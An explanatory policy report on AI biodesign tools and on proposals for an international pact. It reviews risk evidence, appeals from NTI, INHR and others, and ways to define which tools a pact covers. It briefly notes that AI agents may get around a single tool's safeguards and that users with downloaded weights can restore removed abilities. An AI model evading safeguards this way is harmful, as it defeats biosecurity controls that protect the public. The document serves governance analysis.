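# An international pact on AI biodesign tools, and whether a summit of governments, developers and biosecurity experts could draft it

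## What are AI biodesign tools, and why might they need international rules?

An AI biodesign tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Some writers call it a "biological design tool" (BDT), others an "AI-enabled biological tool". Researchers use these models to look for drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes, and many of the models are free to download. A model that can design a useful protein could in principle help someone design a harmful one, and a government that restricts a tool at home does not restrict the copies abroad. Several groups have therefore called for an international pact, or for a standing forum that could prepare one. A pact here means any agreed international text, from a political declaration to a binding treaty. The value of a pact depends on what the tools can do, and there is less evidence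 about that than the most quoted figures suggest.

### From a drug target to a protein

Suppose a company wants a drug against an inflammatory disease and knows which protein on the surface of immune cells sets off the inflammation. Another protein that sticks to the right spot on it, called a "binder", would block the signal. A biologist gives an AI biodesign tool the three-dimensional shape of the target and marks the spot. The tool returns a sequence of letters, each standing for an amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein. The biologist asks for thousands of sequences, uses another model to predict how each would fold, and discards most of them. The laboratory then orders DNA that codes for the best few dozen, puts it into bacteria that make the proteins, and finds that some of them stick to the target.

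Designing binders is one of many uses for these tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About half are for engineering proteins or designing small drug molecules. Others propose changes to genomes or help design vaccines. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as whether a virus will resist a drug, and Epoch AI considers that group particularly relevant to biosecurity.

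A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, learns mainly from text and answers in text. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests because the wording often reveals the purpose. A biodesign tool takes a shape or a sequence as input, which may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine team or from someone who intends harm. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a slide presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, that existing AI rules, with their content filters and refusals, fit these tools badly.

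The tools are also small. Most of the models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the computing power behind the leading language models. A university group can often afford that. Some governments have begun to ask developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, GovAI doubts that such a threshold would catch the risky biodesign tools, because it is unclear how well computing power predicts what they can do.

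For a long time, most people stayed away from AI biodesign tools because they were awkward to use. A user had to know which tool suited the task, type commands, format the input, write small programs to connect the tools and make sense of the output. AI agents, which are language models set up to plan and carry out tasks with other software, can now do part of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief published on 31 July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI companies, explains that the agent picks a suitable tool, explains it to the user or runs it directly, and translates inputs and outputs that are not in ordinary language. The Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents already managed the first steps, choosing and operating tools. It expects that agents will soon run a whole chain of advanced tools, from experimental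 plan to interpreted result.

A pact would have to cover both biodesign tools and the chatbots that operate them as agents, which makes it harder to draft. The Forum also considers safeguards inside a single tool unlikely to be enough, because an agent may get around them.

### More people, or worse harm

The term "AI biorisk" covers two concerns. The first is that AI lowers the barriers to making a biological weapon, so that people who previously could not make one now can. The second is that AI raises the ceiling on harm, so that people who already have the skill can make something worse than before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, describes an especially damaging scenario of the second kind, in which a sophisticated attacker uses AI tools to design an agent far more dangerous than natural pathogens, and its release does as much damage as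 COVID-19 or more.

Experts disagree about which risk should take priority. The Belfer Center at Harvard judges the most immediate risk to be that language models and open-source biological tools, used together, lower the barriers to misuse. GovAI stresses that some biological tools may advance the scientific frontier while doing little to help unskilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, treats the question as unsettled.

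This disagreement affects what a pact should cover. If untrained people are the main danger, chatbot refusals and synthesis screening (the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers) probably provide most of the protection, and a pact could leave biodesign tools nearly untouched. If experts are the main danger, a pact has to cover the tools themselves, perhaps through what NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* calls managed access, where different users get different levels of access. It would also have to account for well-equipped laboratories that can make their own DNA.

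### Sixteen working genomes

The most striking evidence that AI biodesign tools are becoming more capable comes from work on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models that learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, to write complete phage genomes. They posted the preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper on 6 August 2026.

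The team's template was ΦX174, a natural phage that biologists have studied for decades, with just 11 genes in about 5,400 letters of DNA. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers filtered these by computer, then had nearly 300 made as DNA and tested in bacteria. Sixteen worked, a little over 5%. All 16 differed from any known natural phage, and one had a DNA-packaging protein from a distant relative in its shell. The researchers then mixed several of the new phages and tested them on two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture quickly overcame the resistance, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. This is very good news for doctors who hope to treat infections with phages. It also means that a model trained on DNA can write a whole working virus with an ability that its natural relatives in the test lacked.

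The work still required a specialist team. None of six widely used programs could find all 11 genes in the natural phage, so the team wrote its own. The design also relied heavily on the template, so "AI designed a virus" somewhat overstates the AI's role. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains that the team could work with phages safely because they do not infect people. It is unknown how well the method would work with a virus that does. The developers of Evo 2 kept certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of its training data, though Epoch AI warns that users can sometimes restore a missing ability once they have a model's weights.

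### Where the survey figures come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three figures that recur in arguments for regulation: 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, 61.5% of those are fully open source, and only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguard. The figures come from two surveys with different samples.

The 23% comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. They began with 1,131 tools from 76 countries and narrowed these to 57 that RAND considered state of the art. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 (23%) as "Red", for high concern, and 15 as "Amber", for a case-by-case look. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, which appears to mean eight of the 13 (61.5%). Because the index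 rated only state-of-the-art tools, the 23% is not the share of risky tools in the whole field. A Red rating is a judgement about a tool's capabilities, maturity and availability, meant to show which tools deserve closer testing. It does not show that anyone could cause harm with the tool in practice. Eight openly available tools of high concern may still be too many, but negotiating over so few would be very different from negotiating over a quarter of the field.

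The 3% figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 post *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, in which Villalobos and Atanasov reported that "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models had safeguards. Epoch AI's newer survey of 1,196 models puts the share at 3.2%, but this overstates how common safeguards are among biological models, because over half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. Only 1.4% of the remaining biological models have any. The newer survey is much broader, so the difference between the two percentages is not evidence of a trend.

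Epoch AI's totals do not show how many of the risky tools lack a safeguard, which is what a negotiator would want to know. Many of the models it counted do nothing dangerous and need no safeguard. Developers may also have protections that they never wrote down. Epoch AI had a language model extract the data for all but 72 of the entries, although its staff checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard.

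A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. About 23% of the models in the same survey have open weights (the match with RAND's 23% is a coincidence), 58% come with open code for running them, and under 4% are available only through an online interface that the developer controls.

### What people can do with AI help

Biosecurity researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Language models give novices a lot of uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as a control group across eight biology benchmarks. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert score for comparison, the novices beat the experts. They still did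 worse than the language models alone, so they were apparently spoiling some of the models' good answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five laboratory tasks. Together the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless carrier virus from gene therapy as the product. Everyone first took safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic,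 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Both groups got only the goal of each task, with no protocol or teacher. The people who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not prove that chatbots are useless in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of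 statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a model they chose after the fact, the researchers estimate that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

The trial also leaves large gaps. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials on hand, so the trial did not measure how hard it is to obtain either. They did the tasks separately and never had to carry out a whole project. Their chatbots date from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial tested chatbots, and the phage experiment tested design models used by their own developers. Neither measured what happens when an agent runs a biodesign tool for someone who could not have run it alone. This is the most important gap for a pact on biodesign tools,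 and the Frontier Model Forum worries about this combination. Epoch AI examined the AI companies' own tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but concluded that the risk is plausible.

### The sceptics' case

The trial fits rather well with sceptics' older argument that information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and rarely write down. An attacker also has to obtain materials without drawing attention and deliver the agent in a form that survives and spreads. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. A biodesign tool helps with none of this directly, because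 it produces a sequence and all the laboratory work is still to do. Participants in the Boston trial, with or without chatbots, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see how the work is done.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely far too heavily on tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The comparison is limited because explosives, unlike living material, do not die when mishandled. But the trial partly supports their view. Cell culture was supposed to be a classic case of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Cloning DNA and producing the virus stopped nearly everyone.

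The sceptics' case is strong for untrained people, at least as of 2025, but weaker for experts. An expert team already has the laboratory skills and equipment, so design may well be the hard part, and these tools are made for design. Delivery would remain difficult even with a good design. Someone who accepts all of the sceptics' points could still favour rules for the handful of tools that would help an expert most, but would have little reason to want rules for the other thousand.

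### Why one country's rules do not reach far

Biodesign tools are developed in too many countries for one or two governments to regulate them alone. The 57 frontier tools RAND examined come from 24 countries. Universities build most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and about 29% of those with known developers are joint work by organisations from more than one country. A licensing rule in one country would bind only some members of these international teams.

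Open weights make this worse. Once people have copied a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, and anyone with a copy can modify it and remove many of the safeguards. This is the strongest reason for common rules, but it also limits what they can achieve, because a pact would do nothing about weights already in circulation. It could affect later, more capable models and what people do with a design.

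Making a design physical usually requires synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialised companies, often abroad. If suppliers in one country check their orders and suppliers in another do not, the checks mainly shift business to the second country. An outbreak would also spread across borders, so even states with no developers have a stake in how other states handle theirs.

Some of the survey figures make regulating these tools look easier. The United States and China account for most of the models Epoch AI surveyed, so the two governments could cover much of the field if they agreed. Many developers also start from a few common foundation models. Epoch AI counts 253 models adapted from an existing one, and 58 of those build on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Rules for releasing new foundation models might therefore affect many tools that negotiators never discuss.

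### The existing ban, and the forms a new text could take

The main relevant treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose and has no list of forbidden organisms, so it covers pathogens designed with AI as well as natural ones. But the treaty has no specific rules for design software and no verification system for checking that members comply. An attempt to add a verification system failed in 2001. A review of the treaty's first 50 years in force by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the norm against biological weapons is strong, but that states still have trouble turning it into effective institutions.

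Governments that wanted to add an agreement on biodesign tools could choose among several kinds. The least demanding is a political declaration, which can be ready in months and states shared concerns or intentions without creating legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries and the European Union named biotechnology as one of the areas where advanced AI worried them most.

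A code of conduct sets out how the people who do the work should behave. Scientists, universities and companies adopt it voluntarily, but it is harder to ignore when an employer, funder or journal requires it. A technical standard is narrower and much more exact. It might specify how a DNA supplier checks an order, or what tests a developer runs before releasing a model. Experts usually write such standards in bodies like the International Organization for Standardization, and a standard is compulsory only if a law or contract requires it.

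A treaty usually takes years to negotiate and years more to enter into force. It binds only the states that ratify it, but most people who release biodesign tools work at universities. Each government would have to pass its own laws before the treaty affected a research group about to put its model's weights online. A code of conduct could reach that group sooner, but the group would be free to ignore it.

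## Who has called for an international agreement, and what did they ask for?

Since October 2023, researchers, non-profits and company heads have published at least ten appeals that bear on a pact for biodesign tools. Only two call outright for new international rules on AI models, and one of those mentions biology just once. The others call for measures short of a treaty, namely a standing forum, more dialogue, better safeguards or national laws.

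### A forum to set norms

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues made the earliest appeal in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), a report they wrote for NTI after interviews with more than 30 specialists. Their first recommendation was an international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers from companies and universities would meet biosecurity experts from governments and civil society. Together they would develop safeguards for AI models, look out for new risks and build resources that developers could share. The Forum would also establish global norms. These are shared expectations about behavior, so states would not have to ratify them and ignoring them would not break any law.

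Carter and colleagues covered language models, biodesign tools and "automated science", in which AI plans experiments or runs them with laboratory robots. They were more tentative about biodesign tools than about chatbots. They listed access controls for AI models among the safeguards developers should already adopt, but listed control of access to biodesign tools as a question for research. Many of these tools were already open source at the time. Their clearest request for a legal duty was that governments require DNA suppliers to screen synthesis orders.

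They also wanted national governments to make policy much faster, for example by streamlining rulemaking or giving more power to non-governmental bodies. A detailed treaty is hard to amend, so a short agreement that leaves the technical detail to an expert body would suit this goal better.

In June 2024, participants at a meeting that NTI held in Cambridge, England, backed the plan for a forum. *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, an NTI white paper from the same year, explains how the forum might work ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology). NTI objected that a handful of mostly Western countries had led the effort to govern AI, although every country would suffer if someone misused it. One participant in the forum remarked that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI but faces the risks even if it invests nothing.

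NTI, which had the most developed plan, considered three long-term options for the forum. It could join a UN agency or another international standards body, stay independent, or become part of an existing AI organisation. In 2024, NTI thought the political climate made governments unlikely to agree on a new UN body. It saw staying independent as more feasible, with the forum working through a "coalition of the willing", a group of states that go ahead without waiting for the rest. NTI focused on practical work and suggested that one of the first working groups cover safeguards for biodesign tools.

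NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* followed in July 2025. NTI's announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, reported more than 35 signatories, and the list has 43 names. Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Harvard geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Only one signatory listed a leading AI company, Anthropic, as an employer. Everyone signed as an individual, so the signatures don't commit any company, university or government.

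The 43 signatories thought that, without enough safeguards, attackers might be able to design pathogens worse than natural ones within a few years. They were much less specific about what to do, calling on governments, industry, universities, philanthropists and civil society to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". That could include anything from a treaty to a checklist that a university gives its researchers. The vague wording probably made it easier to get such a varied group to sign, but it also means that their signatures don't show support for a pact.

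### A deadline for all of AI

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, is much more demanding, because it seeks a finished agreement and NTI's circle wanted only a process. Its supporters urge governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026, less than three months from now, on red lines for AI, which are limits that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. They want the lines to be clear enough to verify and the agreement to have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

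Engineered pandemics are only one of the dangers the appeal lists, which also include disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The appeal leaves governments to decide where to draw the red lines. A line against making pandemic weapons with AI would be easy to support, but it would largely repeat the BWC's existing ban. A general red line would not settle the difficult question of what a developer may release to the public.

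The supporters also want to hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds. This phrase fits the large AI companies but may not cover a university group with a small protein model, especially if negotiators define "advanced" by the computing power used in training.

A general agreement on AI could still cover biology later. Diplomats sometimes start with a framework convention, a treaty that states common aims and sets up regular meetings, and then add protocols with detailed duties. They did this to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm obligations, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited particular chemicals. A framework convention on AI could have a protocol on biodesign tools, with its own definitions and experts. States that disagreed about military AI or jobs could still agree about biology, but the protocol would have to wait for the parent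 treaty.

The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Governments would have to extend it considerably to cover the release of biodesign tools.

### Texts with Chinese and Russian supporters

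Unofficial talks in 2025 produced two texts that people in both the United States and China accept. That shared acceptance is valuable because most biodesign tools come from these two countries, and a longer or bolder Western text lacks it.

In November, American and Chinese experts met in Beijing for a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not speak for their governments. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) then issued a joint statement with seven requests to "the international community". They want countries to assess new biological risks together, including those from AI, and to invest in technical safeguards for AI tools. They also want experts to write common standards for overseeing research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends, which they hope governments will use as a reference.

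The firmest request is for mandatory checks on both DNA orders and customers, but these would be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so each country would keep its own law. NTI and CACDA ask for international frameworks only for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. They say such organisms should never be created. Agreement may have been easier on mirror life, which does not exist and has no industry to defend it, than on biodesign tools, which thousands of laboratories already use.

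The joint statement also covers only misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists, so neither side had to discuss what the other's government might do with the same tools. That probably made agreement possible, and a pact that began with the same limit would avoid the most sensitive subject in arms control.

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) put twenty recommendations before the BWC in December 2025. INHR, a non-profit with an office in Geneva, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The participants include retired generals, diplomats and company experts from 13 countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and India. The dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024, which met in 2025 in Geneva, in Shanghai and online.

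Sixteen of INHR's 20 recommendations concern what governments should do at home, such as train specialists, test models, name a responsible agency and require DNA suppliers and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers to follow screening rules. Several deal specifically with biodesign tools. INHR wants governments to consider assessing the risk of a biological model before anyone builds it, and to examine when they might limit open access to weights, for instance if a model was trained on a large amount of sensitive biological data. It also wants them to test models, robots and other tools as a connected system, because testing each part alone could miss what they can do together. This would apply to AI agents that operate biodesign tools.

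The four international recommendations are weaker. In three of them, INHR asks governments to consider a way of giving BWC members scientific advice on AI, to name an official contact point, and to share information about threats. The remaining one is the only sentence about a pact: governments should "engage in international dialogues to investigate international agreements", institutions or other measures against the gravest risks. INHR therefore asks for talks about whether to have an agreement, but does not describe one.

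Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Such agreement among American, Chinese and Russian institutions is remarkable, but the members of the working group took part as individuals, and INHR says some may disagree with parts of the text. CNAS helped to draft it but has a policy of not endorsing anything. The drafters also used mild verbs throughout, saying governments should "explore", "consider" and "analyze", so a government could accept all 20 recommendations and change very little.

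### A registry for the most powerful tools

The proposal closest to a pact on biodesign tools comes from *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a short position paper by Wasi, Islam and Priti at the NeurIPS AI conference in December 2025. They argue that governments should control access to the most powerful tools, because they think it is too late to wait until someone tries to physically produce a design.

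Their scheme would start with an international registry that sorts AI models by risk. Lower-tier models would stay open for research. Only vetted users could work with the most capable ones, much as exporters need a licence to sell goods with both civilian and military uses. The scheme would also include an "International Bioscience Response Reserve" to give countries fair access during a health emergency. Poorer states have an obvious reason to ask for such a reserve, since they would otherwise be accepting restrictions on tools owned mostly by richer countries.

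Wasi, Islam and Priti reject synthesis screening as the main defence because, in their view, it depends on fixed lists of known pathogens, and AI can design something that is on no list. This criticism is fair for suppliers that only compare orders with a list. It is weaker for suppliers that also try to predict what a sequence does, as Carter and colleagues had recommended in 2023. Wasi, Islam and Priti also leave out checks on the customer.

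A bigger problem is that they want the registry to guard against states. They say existing safeguards were built to stop non-state actors and are largely useless against a sophisticated state. But states would have to run the registry or at least enforce it. A government that wanted to misuse a powerful biodesign tool could build one in secret and never register it, or could vet its own military scientists. The registry makes more sense as a defence against individuals and groups, the purpose NTI and CACDA chose.

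### Meetings without a drafting task

Several meetings in the first half of 2026 brought together some of the people a drafting summit would need. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation in Washington, reported on a workshop about AI and biology, part of a project that was due to end with a global summit that spring. Some participants stressed the risk of wider access, and others the risk of worse harm. The federation concluded that the two risks together make it hard to rely on a single approach, as governments have often tried to do with weapons of mass destruction. A pact might therefore need separate rules for chatbots and for biodesign tools.

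In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, part of the series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. NTI called it a critical moment for policymakers, scientists, developers and biosecurity experts to work together. A summit to draft a pact would include almost the same groups. But NTI's first priority for the meeting was for developers to build safeguards into their tools, which they can do without an agreement between states.

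*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, ranging from human control over nuclear weapons to protection against disinformation. More than 100 experts from universities, government, civil society and the AI industry discussed the issues at a conference in California on 8 and 9 April. The conference secretariat then adopted the principles, so the experts informed the text but did not vote on it. The principles state that developers should assess dangerous capabilities before they release a model, and that international cooperation should fit with the BWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also state that anyone who restricts access to a dangerous capability should try to reduce states' reasons for wanting it.

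Most of the other proposals omit this last point. A state that believes its rivals are using AI for biological weapons has a motive to avoid any limit on its own tools, and a registry does not remove that motive. Berke and colleagues describe the principles as the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process", open to revision, and do not ask for a treaty.

A week later, leading AI scientists met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started the series in 2023. The participants signed a joint statement that asks states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026),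 a Chinese news item, includes the statement's full English text.

For cyberattacks, the scientists want governments and developers to agree on thresholds. A model that crosses one would have to undergo tests before release, and the developer might have to delay it. They want this written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They don't ask for a compact on biology, perhaps because they expect the biological danger to grow more slowly. That reasoning would be in some tension with their own advice to prepare before a capability appears, and a binding threshold is easier to agree on while few models have reached it.

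Their biological proposals are still among the most concrete in these texts. The scientists want only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until other defences improve. They say developers of open-weight frontier models should learn to filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data. They also want official bodies to get early access to test models that may give substantial biological uplift, under a graded system like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. They call mandatory synthesis screening "an immediate priority" and want governments to coordinate it internationally.

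The statement slightly overstates the evidence when it says that genome language models "have already generated novel viable organisms". This presumably refers to King and colleagues' phages, small viruses modelled closely on a natural one. The statement is more careful about laboratory work, saying that AI had helped non-experts in "some steps" as of mid-2025, which roughly matches the result of the Boston trial.

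### National law for DNA orders

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI published an open letter with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. It is the best-known appeal of the year, but it has little to do with an international pact. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented it as competitors warning Congress about a threat their own technology had helped to create. Semafor summarised it as a joint call for laws to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons.

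The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains a narrower request, which, as the title suggests, is about DNA orders. The foundation organised the letter with another American policy group, the Institute for Progress. In the passage that Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reproduced in its *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, the signatories support mandatory screening and record-keeping "in the United States". They want Congress to act in its current session and set one national standard, and they suggest that individual states consider their own requirements.

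A law of this kind would put duties on DNA suppliers, but not on the AI companies whose chiefs signed the letter or on anyone who develops a biodesign tool. The request may still be sincere, since DNA makers also signed and screening is probably among the most useful safeguards available. However, the letter is poor evidence that AI companies would accept international limits on their models.

The letter could still help a pact indirectly. If Congress passed such a law, American negotiators could offer other countries a rule that American companies already follow. Synthesis screening is also the measure with the widest support. Carter and colleagues, NTI with CACDA, the London scientists and the company heads all want it to be compulsory, and INHR wants governments to set policies for it. An agreement based only on common ground would therefore cover DNA orders but not the design tools. Screening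 those orders would catch some dangerous designs when someone tries to make them.

### A pact assembled from parts

No government wrote any of these texts, and none of the joint statements mentions a draft pact tabled by a government. None of the ten makes a drafting summit one of its main requests. The idea of a summit to draft a pact on biodesign tools combines elements of several calls. The mix of participants comes from NTI, the deadline and the demand for enforcement come from the supporters of red lines, and possible content comes from Wasi, Islam and Priti. The London scientists name the two governments that matter most, and INHR has already brought its recommendations to the BWC. Making one of these proposals does not commit anyone to the combination. James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for an international agreement premature.

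The appeals also have fewer independent supporters than their number suggests. Jaime Yassif of NTI co-wrote the 2023 report and signed both the July 2025 statement and the joint statement with CACDA. Bengio and Yao signed the July statement and helped to found the London dialogue. Five of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations have a member who had signed the July statement. One practical advantage of this overlap is that people in Beijing, Tianjin, Geneva and Washington who would have to work on a text together already know one another.

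| Proposal | Addressed to | AI covered | Text or body requested | Does it ask for a pact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, October 2023 | Developers, governments, biosecurity groups | Language models, biodesign tools, automated science | A standing forum that sets norms | No |
| NTI white paper, 2024 | Prospective members and backers of the forum | The same | An independent forum, perhaps later part of a UN agency | No |
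| NTI statement, July 2025 | Governments, industry, universities, philanthropy, civil society | AI that helps to engineer living systems, including agents | Unspecified governance mechanisms and safeguards | Leaves it open |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Governments | Advanced AI of every kind | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | Yes, for AI in general |
| NTI and CACDA, after the Beijing dialogue of November 2025 | The international community | AI tools for biology, alongside DNA synthesis and mirror life | Mandatory screening under national laws, expert standards | Only frameworks on mirror life |
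| INHR, December 2025 | Governments | Highly capable general and biological models | Mostly national measures | Only talks about possible agreements |
| Wasi, Islam and Priti, December 2025 | The international community | The most powerful biodesign tools | A registry, tiered access and an emergency reserve | Yes, for biodesign tools |
| Berke and colleagues, April 2026 | Developers, governments | AI that affects nuclear or biological security | Seven principles and a continuing process | No |
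| London scientists, April 2026 | States, above all the United States and China, and developers | Frontier AI and dangerous biological capabilities | Coordinated screening, vetted access, official testing | Only a legal compact on cyberattacks |
| Company heads and others, June 2026 | The US Congress | None directly | A national law on screening DNA orders | No |

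## What could a pact require of governments and developers?

A pact's drafters would first have to decide which tools it covers, which is probably the hardest part of the text to write. They could define covered tools by the computing power used to train them, the data they were trained on, or the capabilities they show in tests.

### Compute, data or capability

Computing power is the easiest to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it will learn from. (A token is a small unit of data. In a model of DNA it is often a single letter of the sequence.) The usual rule of thumb is:

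operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ operations. For other models the threshold was 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it still illustrates which models a compute threshold covers. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens of biological sequences takes 6 × 7 billion × 9 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, so the developer would have had to report it. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion such tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold, and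 would not have had to be reported. Yet the smaller model could be more dangerous at a narrow task if its developer chose the training data for that task. The larger model would also have been exempt if its developer had stopped training at 2.3 trillion tokens, just under the threshold.

Adapted models are a further problem, because adapting a model takes little extra computing power. Drafters would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to train the original model. If they did, the pact would cover every student who adapts a large open model for an enzyme project.

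A definition based on training data is closer to the source of the danger. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) takes this as early evidence that data on human-infecting pathogens is important in making a model dangerous. But to apply such a definition, a regulator has to know what data a model was trained on, and developers do not always publish that.

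The most direct way to decide which tools a pact covers is to test what they can do, since ability is what people worry about. But finding out whether the pact covers a tool would then require testing it, so far more tools would need testing than controls. The US government has run into a similar problem with laboratory research. In July 2026 it replaced rules based mainly on lists of pathogens with a policy based on what an experiment could lead to. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions with federal life-science funding now have to assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody considered risky. American rules for DNA suppliers were moving the same way, from checking whether a sequence resembles a known threat to checking what it does. Ram (2026) pointed out in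 *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance was still missing eleven days before the new standard was due.

The three definitions probably work best together. Compute and data are easy to check, so they can be used to pick out the tools that need a test, and the test results can then determine which restrictions apply. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed something close to this in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024. Their proposal would cover models trained with very large computing power on very large amounts of biological data, and also smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Their example of very large computing power was 10²⁶ operations, about 260 times the amount used to train the 7-billion-parameter model above. With a threshold that high, nearly all the models covered would be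 covered because of the rule about sensitive data.

### Can a threshold last?

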